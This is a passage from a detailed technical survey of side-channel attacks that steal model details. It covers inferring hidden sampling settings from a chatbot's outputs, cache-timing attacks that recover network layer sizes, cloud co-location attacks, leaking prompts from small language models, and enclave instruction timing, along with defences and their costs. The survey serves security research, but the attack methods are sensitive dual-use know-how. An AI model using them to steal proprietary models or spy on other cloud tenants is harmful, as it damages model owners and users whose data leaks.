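In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) look for prompts where the attacker can predict the probability of each answer. When asked repeatedly to roll a 20-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers, which suggested that sampling had cut off the others. Four prompts gave estimates of *p*, the top-*p* sampling threshold, between 0.74 and 0.86, with an average of 0.81, but nobody outside OpenAI could check the result.

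The die rolls are weaker evidence of the sampling settings than they appear, because the missing numbers may simply have been ones the model rarely chose. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models fail to choose uniformly when asked to, at every temperature, top-k and top-p value tested, including with top-k or top-p switched off. Ippolito and colleagues also point out that a service might reuse stored answers, which would look like a model that always picks the top token. If a service sent queries at random to several models, each picking its top token, the result could look like top-k sampling.

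### Defences and later services

As a defence, Naseh and colleagues suggest replacing a generated token with another likely one 10% of the time. With this change, the attack estimated a temperature of 0.8 as 0.92 and a *p* of 0.8 as 0.90. The text also became less predictable, by under 10% on a standard measure, and customers might not welcome random substitutions. An attacker who knew about the defence might be able to correct for it by applying it to their own model and measuring how far the estimates shift.

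OpenAI's users, like Google Cloud's, set the temperature themselves, from 0 to 2 according to *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), so there is no hidden temperature to steal. The more likely victims are companies that build products on someone else's model and choose the settings themselves, or providers that ignore the user's settings, as with Claude Opus 4.7. Models that write out hidden reasoning before they answer are harder to attack by counting, because the reasoning can differ each time and change the probabilities for the answer's first token.

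Customers can use the same leak to check whether a provider is using its stated settings. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those expected at the stated settings. The test can detect a changed temperature or nucleus threshold.

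## Reading a network's layers from the processor cache

A program that shares a processor with a victim model can work out the sizes of the model's layers without querying it. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020) demonstrated this in *Cache Telepathy* on image classifiers running on ordinary processors. The attacker times the processor's cache to see which parts of a mathematical library the victim is using, counts how often it uses them, and calculates the layer sizes from the counts. This method doesn't need a metamodel or thousands of example networks. The 2018 preprint of *Cache Telepathy* differs from the final paper in several numbers and some conclusions.

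### Cache hits and misses

A processor can calculate much faster than main memory can supply data, so it keeps copies of recently used data and instructions in small, fast caches. It gets the next item quickly if that item is already in a cache (a hit), and otherwise has to wait for main memory (a miss).

In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner timed reads from cache and main memory on a four-core Intel chip. Each core had its own small caches, and all four shared a 6-megabyte last-level cache. Reading from the nearest cache took 44 clock cycles, including the timing overhead, while over 98% of reads from main memory took between 270 and 290. The shared cache is a few dozen cycles slower than the nearest one, so they could safely treat any read under 120 cycles as a cache hit.

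Programs can't normally read each other's data, but they can share a cache. One program's activity changes what is in the cache, and another program can detect the change by timing its own reads. There are two main ways to do this.

Flush+Reload requires the attacker and the victim to share some memory. This is common, because operating systems save space by keeping one read-only copy of a library that several programs use. The attacker removes one line of the library (64 bytes) from every cache, waits briefly, and then times a read of that line. A fast read means that another program, probably the victim, has used the line in the meantime.

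Prime+Probe works without shared memory. A cache consists of many small sets, and each line of memory can go into only one of them. The attacker fills a set with their own data, waits, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. If the victim has used a line that belongs in the same set, that line pushes out some of the attacker's data and the read is slower. Liu, Yarom and colleagues made this work between virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks are Practical*. The signal is coarser than with Flush+Reload because the attacker sees activity only in a whole set, not in a particular line (TU Graz teaching slides, 2025).

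In Cache Telepathy, the attacker watches the library's instructions without looking at the model's weights or inputs. A processor must fetch a function's instructions before running them, so the attacker can tell from the cache which function ran recently.

### Layers as matrix multiplications

Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying an *a* × *b* matrix by a *b* × *c* matrix gives an *a* × *c* matrix and takes *a* × *b* × *c* multiplications.

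In a fully connected layer, the weight matrix has one row for each input and one column for each output. The first such layer in the small image classifier has 400 inputs and 120 outputs. To process a batch of *B* photographs, the program multiplies a *B* × 400 matrix of inputs by a 400 × 120 matrix of weights. An attacker who learns the dimensions of the weight matrix therefore knows how many inputs and outputs the layer has.

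The program first has to rearrange a convolutional layer into matrices. For example, a layer might receive 64 channels and apply 128 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, with an output of 56 by 56 for each filter. Every filter covers all 64 channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. The program writes each filter as a row of 576 numbers, which gives a matrix with 128 rows. It then copies the patch of input under the filter at each of the 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions and writes each patch as a column of a second matrix.

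| Matrix | General size | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | filters × (input channels × filter width²) | 128 × 576 |
| Patches | (input channels × filter width²) × output positions | 576 × 3,136 |
| Output | filters × output positions | 128 × 3,136 |

One multiplication of the filter matrix by the patch matrix now computes the whole layer's output. An attacker who learns the matrix dimensions 128, 576 and 3,136, and knows that the layer receives 64 channels, can calculate the filter width as √(576/64) = 3.

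This rearrangement, called im2col, is the "de facto" way of turning convolutions into matrix multiplications, according to *Characterizing and Demystifying the Implicit Convolution Algorithm on Commercial Matrix-Multiplication Accelerators* (2021). It uses a lot of memory. In the example, almost every pixel appears in nine patches, so the patch matrix is nine times as large as the layer's input. Some software therefore avoids building the full matrix, and some computes convolutions by different methods. The preprint suggests that similar cache attacks would work on two of those methods, but Yan and colleagues did not test this.

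### Counting the blocks

The example layer requires about 231 million multiplications, but its two input matrices contain only 1.9 million numbers. Each number in the patch matrix is used in 128 multiplications, and each weight in 3,136. If the processor fetched a number from main memory every time, it would spend most of its time waiting.

*Anatomy of High-Performance Matrix Multiplication*, by Goto and van de Geijn, describes the standard solution. The library cuts the matrices into blocks small enough for the caches, copies a block into a continuous stretch of memory, and does as much work as possible with it before moving on. OpenBLAS, a free library, works this way, and its block sizes are in its public source code. On the computer that Yan and colleagues used, OpenBLAS divided the output positions into blocks of 512 and the patch length into blocks of 256, and it copied the filters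 in strips of 24.

For the example layer, the library would go through these steps:

1. It copies one block of patches.
2. It copies the filters in six strips, since 128/24 is a little over five, and multiplies after each strip.
3. It copies the other six blocks of patches, since 3,136/512 is a little over six and makes seven blocks in all, and multiplies after each one.
4. It repeats all of this twice more, because a patch length of 576 requires three blocks of 256.

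One function in the library copies patches and another copies filters. An attacker who watches one line of instructions in each function would see one patch copy, six filter copies and six more patch copies, and would see this sequence three times.

These counts give only a range for each dimension. Seven blocks of 512 could mean anything from 3,073 to 3,584 positions. The attacker can narrow the range by timing the blocks, because OpenBLAS divides the last part of the work equally between the last two blocks. In this case it would use five blocks of 512 positions and two of 288. If the time for a block is proportional to its size, then

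positions = (blocks − 2) × 512 + 2 × 512 × (time for a short block / time for a full block)

A short block would take 288/512 = 0.5625 times as long as a full one, and the formula gives 5 × 512 + 2 × 288 = 3,136. A small timing error changes the estimate only slightly, so an attacker who measured the ratio as 0.57 would get 3,144. The same method gives the patch length, from one full block of 256 and two short ones of 160.

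An attacker can find the number of filters without timing, because the strips are so narrow. Six strips mean between 121 and 144 filters. Designers usually choose round numbers, so Yan and colleagues assume a multiple of 64, which leaves 128.

The timing method gives only a range for small matrix dimensions. If a dimension is no more than twice the block size, the library splits it into two equal short blocks or doesn't split it at all, so the attacker has no full block for comparison. The limits on this computer were 1,024 positions and a patch length of 512. The first layer of the small image classifier has 784 positions and a patch length of 75, so the attack could not determine either exactly.

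### From matrix sizes to an architecture

When a network processes one photograph at a time, it performs one matrix multiplication for each convolutional or fully connected layer. With a batch, a convolutional layer performs a separate multiplication for each photograph, while a fully connected layer handles the whole batch in one. The attacker can therefore find the batch size by counting how many multiplications of the same size occur in a row. Some networks have several identical layers in a row, which would also produce repeated multiplications, but the attacker could avoid this ambiguity by using a convolutional layer whose size occurs only once.

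The attacker finds the filter widths layer by layer, starting from the first. The first layer's number of input channels is public, since customers know what kind of picture to send, and each later layer receives as many channels as the previous layer has filters.

Padding is a border of zeros that designers often add to a layer's input so that its output doesn't shrink. Suppose the layer before the example layer also produced outputs of 56 by 56. Without padding, a 3 by 3 filter would fit in only 54 by 54 positions, or 2,916. The attacker measured about 3,136, so the designer must have added a border one pixel wide.

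Pooling shows up as a drop in the number of positions from one layer to the next. If the number falls from 3,136 to 784, for example, the width and height have halved. But a layer can also halve them by moving its filters two pixels at a time (a stride of two). The matrix sizes are the same in both cases, so Yan and colleagues could not distinguish them.

ResNet and many later networks also have shortcuts, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Three clues help to find them:

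- Adding two outputs takes time, so there is an unusually long gap before the next multiplication.
- The two outputs must have the same dimensions, which limits where the shortcut can start.
- Some layers can't follow each other directly. A layer with 256 filters can't feed one with a patch length of 64, because 64/256 is not the square of a whole number.

Activation functions don't involve matrix multiplication, so the attacker has to identify them another way. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is simple enough to compute directly. Sigmoid and tanh are harder to compute, so programs usually call a standard mathematics library for them, and an attacker can watch for those calls. Nearly all convolutional layers use ReLU or a close variant.

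An attacker must still partly guess a filter's shape, because a 2 by 4 filter has as many weights as a 1 by 8 filter. Yan and colleagues assume that filters are square, as they nearly always are. The attacker also can't tell from matrix sizes whether a pooling step takes the largest value or the average.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in a simple sequence. ResNet-50 is deeper and has shortcut connections. Both networks repeat the same few kinds of layer, so the results cover only the distinct ones, which are five layers in VGG-16 and four modules (groups of three or four layers) in ResNet-50.

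The victim and the attacker ran as separate programs on different cores of a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel processor. They shared only the last-level cache, which the attacker checked every 2,000 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at 3 gigahertz. In one recording, the victim copied a block of the first matrix, then 11 strips of the second, then two more blocks of the first. Since each full strip covers 24, the dimension must be between 241 and 264, and 256 is the only multiple of 64 in that range.

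Prime+Probe was much noisier than Flush+Reload because the processor doesn't always evict the data the attacker expects. The regularity of matrix multiplication helped Yan and colleagues remove the noise. A real copy causes a long run of cache misses, and copies occur at steady intervals, so the researchers discarded short runs and runs that didn't fit those intervals.

With OpenBLAS, they always recovered the number of filters with what they call "negligible error". That seems generous for at least one layer of ResNet-50, where they measured 118 filters instead of 128, about 8% too low, although rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 corrected it. Using Flush+Reload, they measured the number of positions and the patch length with only small errors for VGG-16, for the first module of ResNet-50 and for most of the last module. For one layer, they measured 3,072 positions instead of 3,136,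 which is 2% too low.

For most layers in the two middle modules of ResNet-50, the matrices were so small that the measurements gave only ranges. Yan and colleagues could often narrow these by using the rules that connect neighbouring layers. For example, the measurements showed that one layer had between 524 and 1,536 positions. The layer before it had about 3,072, and the number can fall only by a factor that is the square of a whole number. Only dividing by 4 gives a result within the range, so the width and height had halved. This gives an estimate of 768 positions, close to the true number of 784.

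Sometimes the measurements fit more than one architecture. Another layer had a patch length between 68 and 384. If its input came from the layer with the measured 118 filters, its own filters had to be 1 by 1, because 2-by-2 filters would require a patch length of 472. But its input might have come from the previous module, which implies a different patch length that is also within the range. Long gaps between multiplications are the main sign of a shortcut, but they could not resolve such ambiguities in the last two modules, because the multiplications there were small and the operations between them were too quick.

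The attack therefore ends with a candidate set instead of a single architecture. These are the sizes of the sets in the final paper:

| Attack and library | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | More than 5.4 × 10¹² | More than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Flush+Reload, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe, OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload, MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe, MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

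The number of candidates before the attack depends on what counts as a reasonable architecture. Yan and colleagues allow 32 possible numbers of filters and 11 filter widths, so each convolutional layer has 32 × 11 = 352 options. For VGG-16, the final paper counts five distinct layers, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates. The preprint counts all 13 convolutional layers and all three fully connected ones, which gives more than 4 × 10³⁵. Both versions end with 16 candidates, but the final paper's comparison is fairer because it counts only the distinct layers both before and after the attack. For ResNet-50, the starting number is essentially the same in both versions, and the preprint gives it as more than 5.8 × 10⁴⁶.

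Yan and colleagues don't break down the number 16, but it may come from the confusion between pooling and stride. VGG-16 shrinks its images at four places, between its five groups of convolutional layers, and two options at each place would give 16 combinations.

The source code of MKL, Intel's own library, is secret, but Yan and colleagues found its block sizes by running it on larger and larger matrices and noting when the number of blocks went up. MKL was still harder to attack because it handles small matrices differently. It cuts them only along the longest dimension and skips the copying. The attacker can estimate the longest dimension and the product of the other two, but not those two separately. Prime+Probe gave no useful information in these cases, which explains the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates for ResNet-50. Without the last module, whose matrices are small, there would be 41,472 candidates.

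The preprint says that Prime+Probe is as accurate as Flush+Reload, but reports network results only for Flush+Reload. The final paper shows that the two are about equally accurate for OpenBLAS but not for MKL. The difference matters because Prime+Probe is the more realistic attack in a cloud, where, according to the final paper, most providers no longer let customers share identical memory.

To choose among the candidates, an attacker could train each one on the victim's answers and keep the most accurate. Yan and colleagues assume that training each network takes two days on a graphics processor at $3 an hour, or $144. Training 16 candidates would cost about $2,000, 512 would cost $74,000, and 6,144 would cost over $884,000. These sums leave out any uncertainty about how often each layer or module repeats. But an attacker who found that one candidate matched a published design such as VGG-16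 would probably try it first and might need to train only one network.

### What the attack assumes

The attacker's program has to run on the same processor chip as the victim. Yan and colleagues rely on earlier research for ways to achieve this in a cloud. They also note that some machine learning services let customers upload their own code, so an attacker could look like an ordinary customer. They ran their own tests on a single workstation with one operating system, not between virtual machines.

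The attacker also has to know which machine learning framework and matrix library the victim uses. This is a fairly safe assumption, since a few free frameworks and libraries are very widely used. But the attacker also has to know the block sizes, which vary with the processor and the type of number.

The victim model ran on a single thread, so one core did all its work in order. A service that splits each multiplication among several cores would produce overlapping copies of the pattern, which would be harder to read. Yan and colleagues don't report testing this. They justify attacking ordinary processors by saying that companies such as Facebook and Amazon used them for inference. Today's large language models mostly run on graphics processors, which have different caches and libraries.

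### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence would be to stop cutting matrices into blocks, but this would make the library far too slow. A milder change is to remove the special treatment of the first block, in which the library copies the filters in narrow strips. According to the paper's preprint, the loss of speed would be tolerable and the attacker would need much more detailed timing to recover two of the three dimensions precisely. According to the final version, however, the change makes the attack only slightly harder.

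Smaller matrices would help the defender, because the attacker gets only ranges for their dimensions. Yan and colleagues suggest quantisation, which stores each number with fewer digits, but their reasoning is doubtful because quantisation doesn't change the number of rows or columns. It might still help if the library then used larger blocks, because more matrices would fall below the limit. Even then, layers with very large matrices would remain exposed.

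A provider could also give every customer a separate server, which would stop the attack but waste a lot of computing capacity. Switching off shared memory would waste much less, but it stops only Flush+Reload.

Another option is to divide the last-level cache between customers, which Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) can do on some processors. According to the preprint, this would probably cause some loss of speed, because each program has less cache and the matrix library has to use smaller blocks, but it is "likely a good trade-off".

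In *CATalyst*, Liu, Ge and colleagues measured how much a related defence slows programs down. CAT allowed only four partitions on the processors of the time, too few for a cloud server with many customers, so they used it to reserve a small part of the cache. Each customer can keep a few pages of sensitive code or data there that nobody else can push out. This slowed two standard collections of test programs by 0.7% and 0.5% on average.

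Those figures don't show the overhead of protecting a neural network. In their example, a customer gets at most eight 4-kilobyte pages, or 32 kilobytes. That might be enough for the copying functions that Yan and colleagues watched. But a single 512 by 256 block of eight-byte numbers takes up a megabyte, which exceeds that limit, so an attacker could watch the matrices instead of the code.

CAT is also less secure than it first appeared. Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee got around it in *On the Effectiveness of Intel’s CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology* (2024) by attacking the cache directory, an index the processor uses to track which core holds which data. CAT doesn't divide this index between customers. Intel confirmed their conclusion that CAT is not an effective defence.

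The same directory attack weakens a protection that newer server processors provide by accident. Prime+Probe on the last-level cache originally relied on the shared cache holding a copy of everything in each core's private caches, so that evicting a line from the shared cache removed it everywhere. Many newer server chips have dropped this requirement, which makes it harder for an attacker to clear the victim's private caches. However, a line evicted from the directory must still leave the private caches, so an attacker can fill the directory instead.

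Yan and colleagues also list several cache designs from research, such as SHARP and CEASER, meant to prevent this kind of spying. They expect these designs to stop the attack with a moderate loss of speed, but only if manufacturers build them into processors.

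## Cache attacks on other software and in public clouds

An attacker using Cache Telepathy must know how the victim's matrix library divides its work. Other researchers have recovered architectures through cache attacks on different software, including programs that have no separate matrix library. But most of them ran their tests on a single computer they controlled, and spying on a stranger in a commercial cloud is harder.

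### Counting calls to the framework

A framework such as TensorFlow has a function for each kind of layer and calls it once for each layer of that kind in the network. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* presents DeepRecon, an attack that uses Flush+Reload to watch ten functions. Eight correspond to parts of a network, such as convolutional layers, ReLUs and pooling steps, so the attacker learns how many there are of each and in what order they run. Another function shows when a new query begins, and the last runs only in training, once for each layer whose weights are changing. Owners often start from a public model and retrain only the last few layers, and an attacker who watches the training can tell how many they retrained.

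On an Intel i7 processor, the attacker's counts for VGG19 after one query had a total error of 1.1 on average, out of 62. For ResNet50, the total error was 2.3 out of about 170. The errors had no pattern, and they probably came from other programs using the cache or from victim calls that happened during the attacker's reads.

The counts don't include the sizes of the layers, but they are enough to pick a network from a list. Simple classifiers trained on the counts from 13 public networks identified the right one 90% of the time on average, and the right family 99% of the time. However, a private network with the same layers as ResNet50 but different widths would give the same counts.

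An attacker who also watches the matrix library can get the sizes, but only if the CPU does the arithmetic. The framework's functions should be visible even when a GPU does the arithmetic, because they belong to a part of TensorFlow that doesn't depend on the hardware.

The owner can confuse the attacker by running a tiny decoy network at the same time, since the attacker can't tell which network called a function. In tests, this raised the attacker's total error on ResNet50 from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211. It also made each inference take 33% to 47% longer.

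### Designs outside the known families

Owners have the most to lose when someone steals an unusual architecture, and a list of public networks does little to help an attacker steal one. Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020), in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time*, reconstructed two such architectures. They again used Flush+Reload to record framework calls, but they also timed each operation and counted the matrix multiplications inside it.

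One target was the first part of MalConv, which reads the raw bytes of a program and decides whether it is malicious. The trace showed the operations in order, including a multiplication that joins two branches of the network, but not where the branches began. Hong and colleagues therefore listed all 20 ways to connect the operations, given that the multiplication takes two inputs and the others take one. They then compared the recorded times with a table of times from their own runs and rejected every candidate whose layer sizes didn't fit together, which left only the correct one.

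The other target, ProxylessNAS-CPU, is an image classifier found by an automated architecture search. It has too many operations to list every possible connection. But such searches usually build networks from repeating blocks, so the researchers looked for sequences that recurred in the trace. They found nine possible blocks and used them to generate 180,224 candidate architectures.

They eliminated these by working out the layer sizes. For example, the network contains depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately and so need one matrix multiplication per channel. In one of these layers, the researchers counted 143 multiplications. Designers normally use an even number of channels, which left 142 or 144, and the correct number was 144. Again, only the correct architecture remained.

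The reconstruction took 12 hours of processor time. Hong and colleagues compare this with 40,000 hours on graphics processors for a search from scratch, but that figure is for an earlier design, NASNet. The search for ProxylessNAS reportedly took 200 hours.

Hong and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knew the rules of the automated search in advance, including which operations it could use and that a block contained at most nine of them. If the attacker did not know these rules, many more candidates would remain. The attacker must also have the same version of the framework as the victim and share its memory.

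Hong and colleagues are less optimistic about decoys than the DeepRecon paper, although several researchers worked on both papers. They point out that an attacker who watches many queries could search for the repeating sequence to separate the real network from the decoy. They also suggest adding useless layers, padding the matrices with zeros and changing the order of independent operations. All of these take extra time or memory, and repeated observation would also defeat the padding.

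### Matching whole traces

Both of these attacks require shared memory. *GANRED* (2020), by Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava, uses Prime+Probe, which requires only a shared cache. The attacker also doesn't have to study any library. They build a copy of the victim one layer at a time, run it, and compare its cache trace with the victim's, keeping the layer that gives the closest match before moving on to the next.

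Working layer by layer greatly reduces the search. If 13 convolutional layers had 352 options each, as in Yan and colleagues' count, the attacker would need at most 4,576 comparisons, provided every choice was right the first time, rather than the about 10³³ needed to test every combination.

GANRED recovered the exact structure of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and of VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All four are simple chains of layers, so these results don't show whether the attack works on networks with shortcuts. The attack also assumes that a layer leaves a similar trace in the attacker's copy and in the victim.

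### Compiled networks

That assumption fails for networks compiled with a deep learning compiler, which turns a trained model into a standalone program. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the compiler generates new code for each network, and the same kind of layer can leave quite different traces from one network to another. There is also no shared library for an attacker to watch, so DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy do not work.

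But the compiler's cache optimizations create a new leak. The compiler sets block sizes to suit each layer, so each layer runs as a distinctive loop that repeats a pattern of memory accesses a certain number of times. The attacker records the cache activity with Prime+Probe and analyses it with two neural networks. One converts the pattern into a short list of numbers that changes little with noise. The other finds the points where the pattern restarts, which gives the number of repeats. The attacker then looks for the closest match in a database of layers they have compiled and recorded themselves.

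Liu and colleagues collected 372 layers from 30 public image classifiers. They kept the two victims, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data and attacked them on an Intel desktop processor. They tested two compilers, TVM and Glow, and monitored either the small private cache of the victim's core or the large cache shared by all cores. The table gives the share of layer types and layer settings, such as filter sizes and channel numbers, that they identified correctly.

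| Compiler and victim | Types, private cache | Settings, private cache | Types, shared cache | Settings, shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TVM, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.6% |
| TVM, VGG16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ResNet18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, VGG16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The attack worked better through the shared cache, which is surprising because that cache is slower to check and usually noisier. Liu and colleagues traced much of the difference to inefficient code from Glow. In one layer, the inner loop read 1,024 lines of memory, twice as many as the private cache can hold, so every part of that cache looked busy and the attacker learned almost nothing. The shared cache is large enough for the pattern to remain visible.

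The traces don't show how the layers connect, but matching the layers' input and output sizes reduced the possible arrangements from over ten million to 16 for VGG16 and 80 for ResNet18. Like a metamodel, DeepCache can identify only what is in its database, although adding a layer to it is fairly easy. The attacker must also know which compiler the victim used.

### Spying on a neighbour in a public cloud

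An attacker in a cloud must first get a program onto the same machine as the victim. Cloud companies assign customers to machines automatically and don't tell them who else is using the same machine. Even so, a 2015 study found that an attacker could arrange to share a machine with a victim in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, according to The Register's *Researchers steal data from shared cache of two cloud VMs* (2017).

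Some attacks need more than a shared machine. Most clouds no longer share memory between customers, so DeepRecon and the 2020 reconstructions would not work there as tested. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) report in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* that providers also generally stop two customers from using the same core at the same time, which rules out DeepCache's attack on the private cache. The remaining method is Prime+Probe on the shared cache, which GANRED and the other version of DeepCache use.

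Noise also makes this method difficult, because many customers use the shared cache at once and their activity looks much like the victim's. The noise interferes with the attacker's preparations as well. For each cache set they want to watch, the attacker needs a group of their own memory addresses that will fill it. A typical server in Google's Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on demand, has 57,344 such sets. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the best existing methods would need at least 14.6 hours to prepare for all of them, but programs on such services often stay on one machine for only minutes.

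The shared cache on newer Intel server chips no longer duplicates the contents of the private caches, so the attacker also has to fill the cache directory. For reasons like these, Amazon dismissed Prime+Probe attacks on the shared cache as impractical in its security documentation.

Zhao and colleagues showed that such an attack can work on Cloud Run. They used a core's private cache to discard unsuitable addresses, then a binary search to find the ones they needed. This cut the preparation for all 57,344 sets to 2.4 minutes on average, with a median success rate of 99.1%. An attacker who knows the target's position within a page of memory needs only 896 of the sets, which is presumably why the complete attack took even less time.

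To find the set the victim was using, they looked for accesses that recurred at a regular frequency, since other customers' activity is less regular. The search took 6.1 seconds and succeeded 94.1% of the time. Once their program was on the victim's machine, the whole attack took 19 seconds on average and recovered a median of 81% of the secret bits they wanted.

Those bits were part of a cryptographic secret, not a neural network. The victim program had a known weakness and signed messages using ECDSA, a common digital signature method. Each signature uses a new secret number, called a nonce, and someone who learns enough about these numbers can calculate the signing key.

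The 81% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how much of an architecture an attacker could recover. A network should be easier to attack in that it repeats nearly the same operations for every query, whereas a nonce is used only once, so an attacker could combine many recordings. If the matrix library is public, an attacker can also easily look up a function's position within a page. But reconstructing an architecture requires a usable record of every layer. *DeepCache* also relied on unusually large memory pages to prepare its attack on the shared cache, and Cloud Run doesn't offer them. Zhao and colleagues' method works without them, but neither team tested the two techniques together.

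Most of the servers in these tests had Intel's Skylake-SP (2017) or Cascade Lake-SP (2019) processors. Zhao and colleagues expect their techniques to work on any modern Intel server with the same kind of cache, and believe that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds may also be vulnerable. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), a later article by the same team, reports that cloud companies remain sceptical, especially about whether an attacker can reach the victim's machine and cope with the noise.

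None of the neural-network attacks described here targeted a model in commercial use. The researchers attacked only published networks, so they could check their answers. An attack on a secret commercial architecture would be harder to verify, and someone who stole one would have little reason to publish the attack.

### When another chip does the arithmetic

Moving inference to accelerators, such as graphics processors, removes much of the signal. In a data centre, a graphics processor usually has its own memory and caches, so the matrices do not pass through the main processor's cache during the arithmetic. The main processor still starts each operation.

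This is a problem for all the attacks that could work in a cloud. GANRED and DeepCache use Prime+Probe to observe the arithmetic itself, so they work only if the arithmetic runs on the main processor. Framework calls still run there, but DeepRecon uses Flush+Reload to watch them. An attacker could try watching the calls with Prime+Probe instead, but the measurements would be noisier and still wouldn't reveal the layer sizes.

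Liu and colleagues say that Amazon and Meta compile some networks for Intel's ordinary processors, but that companies use compilers mainly for cheaper, lower-power hardware. The models at risk are therefore probably much smaller than the leading language models.

On some chips, the main processor and the graphics processor share a cache. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SLAC*, used this shared cache to spy on the graphics processor in Apple's M1 chip from a program on the main processor. They recovered data passing through the models rather than the models' architectures. For networks that analyse graphs, they reconstructed about 90% of the connections in the graphs. For two small language models, TinyLlama and GPT-2 Medium, they identified keywords in the prompts with up to 94.8% accuracy and the models' responses with up to 88.9%.

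## Timing single instructions inside a protected enclave

A company that rents a server can put its model inside an enclave, so that even the server's owner can't read it. But the owner can still pause the enclave after every instruction and time each one. *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used these timings to recover the architectures of small convolutional networks from Intel's enclaves.

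### What an enclave hides

Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), encrypts the enclave's memory. The model's owner has to trust Intel's processor but not the company that runs the server, so SGX must protect the enclave from an attacker who controls the operating system. The attacker could also be someone who bought a device with a model on it and took full control of its software.

The operating system still handles interrupts and manages the enclave's memory in 4-kilobyte pages, so the attacker can also see which page the enclave is using. Intel tells developers that SGX "is not designed to handle side channel attacks or reverse engineering" and that they must protect their own programs, as Constable, Van Bulck and colleagues (2023) note in *AEX-Notify*.

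### Running one instruction at a time

Researchers usually attack SGX with a free tool called SGX-Step. It sets the processor's timer just before the enclave resumes. When the timer runs out, the processor finishes its current instruction, saves the enclave's state and returns control to the operating system. The attacker notes the time, sets the timer again and resumes the enclave.

Constable and colleagues found that SGX-Step can interrupt an enclave after a single instruction because it slows that instruction down. The timer alone seems too imprecise for this, since some instructions take less than one clock cycle and the measured arrival times of the interrupts had a standard deviation of 73 cycles. The operating system keeps a marker that shows whether a program has used a region of memory. If the marker is off, the processor has to switch it on before the instruction can finish, which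 is slow. On one Intel chip, this lengthened the memory lookup from about 27 cycles to 666. The attacker switches the marker off before every step, so the interrupt nearly always arrives during this delay. If the marker is still off afterwards, the interrupt came too early and the attacker ignores that step.

The interrupt has to wait for the instruction to finish, so the measured time depends partly on the instruction. But it also includes the time to resume the enclave, which can be thousands of cycles, compared with a few for a typical instruction. A single measurement therefore reveals very little about the instruction. Park and colleagues averaged ten runs for each network they used for training and fifty for each victim. Since some runs miss an instruction, they aligned the runs by memory page and, for each page, averaged only the runs with the most common number of instructions.

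### From times to functions

Different layers call different functions. In Darknet, a free neural network library, a softmax layer (which turns scores into probabilities) calls a single main function. A convolutional layer calls a series of functions that rearrange the input into patches, multiply matrices and apply the activation function. It skips the rearrangement if its filters are 1 by 1, so the list of functions alone reveals something about filter size.

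Park and colleagues trained a neural network to read 500 measurements at a time and label each with the function that was running. They got the training labels by running their own networks with SGX's debugging features. They merged functions with nearly identical timing patterns into groups. They split Darknet's activation function into its types, such as linear and sigmoid, because each type runs different code.

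The attacker then removes the repeated labels, which leaves a sequence of functions. One function runs at the start of every layer, so the attacker can count the layers and compare each layer's sequence with a list of known ones. If none matches exactly, the attacker picks the one that requires the fewest changes to match.

### Counting loops

A layer's dimensions determine how many times its loops repeat. In TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices, a convolution uses three nested loops to calculate each output number. The outer two go through the filter's rows and columns, and the innermost goes through the input channels, multiplying one input by one weight on each pass.

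The first layer of the small image classifier has 5 by 5 filters over three colour channels. The program would make three quick passes, one for each channel, and then run extra instructions to move to the next position in the filter. After 25 groups of three passes, it would store the result. An attacker who saw this pattern would know that the layer has three input channels and that the filter covers 25 positions, so it must be 5 by 5 if it is square.

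The number of stored results gives the number of filters. This layer stores 4,704 results. Without padding, a 5 by 5 filter fits in 28 × 28 = 784 positions on a 32 by 32 photograph, so the layer must have 4,704/784 = 6 filters. The photograph can't have a border two pixels wide, because the filter would then fit in 1,024 positions, and 4,704 is not a multiple of 1,024.

In TensorFlow Lite, the innermost loop calls a small function twice per pass, so the function labels are enough to count the passes of most loops. Many of Darknet's loops run inside one function, so counting their passes requires a second stage. Park and colleagues divide the function into basic blocks, which are pieces of code that always run from beginning to end. They compare the measurements with reference times for each block and find the most likely path through the function, allowing only jumps that the code can make.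 For example, a fully connected layer uses a loop to add a constant to each output. If the path is A-B-C-B-C-B-C-D, the loop ran three times and the layer has three outputs.

Counting individual passes gives the exact size of a matrix dimension, as long as the attacker doesn't miscount, whereas Cache Telepathy often gave only a range.

### How much they recovered

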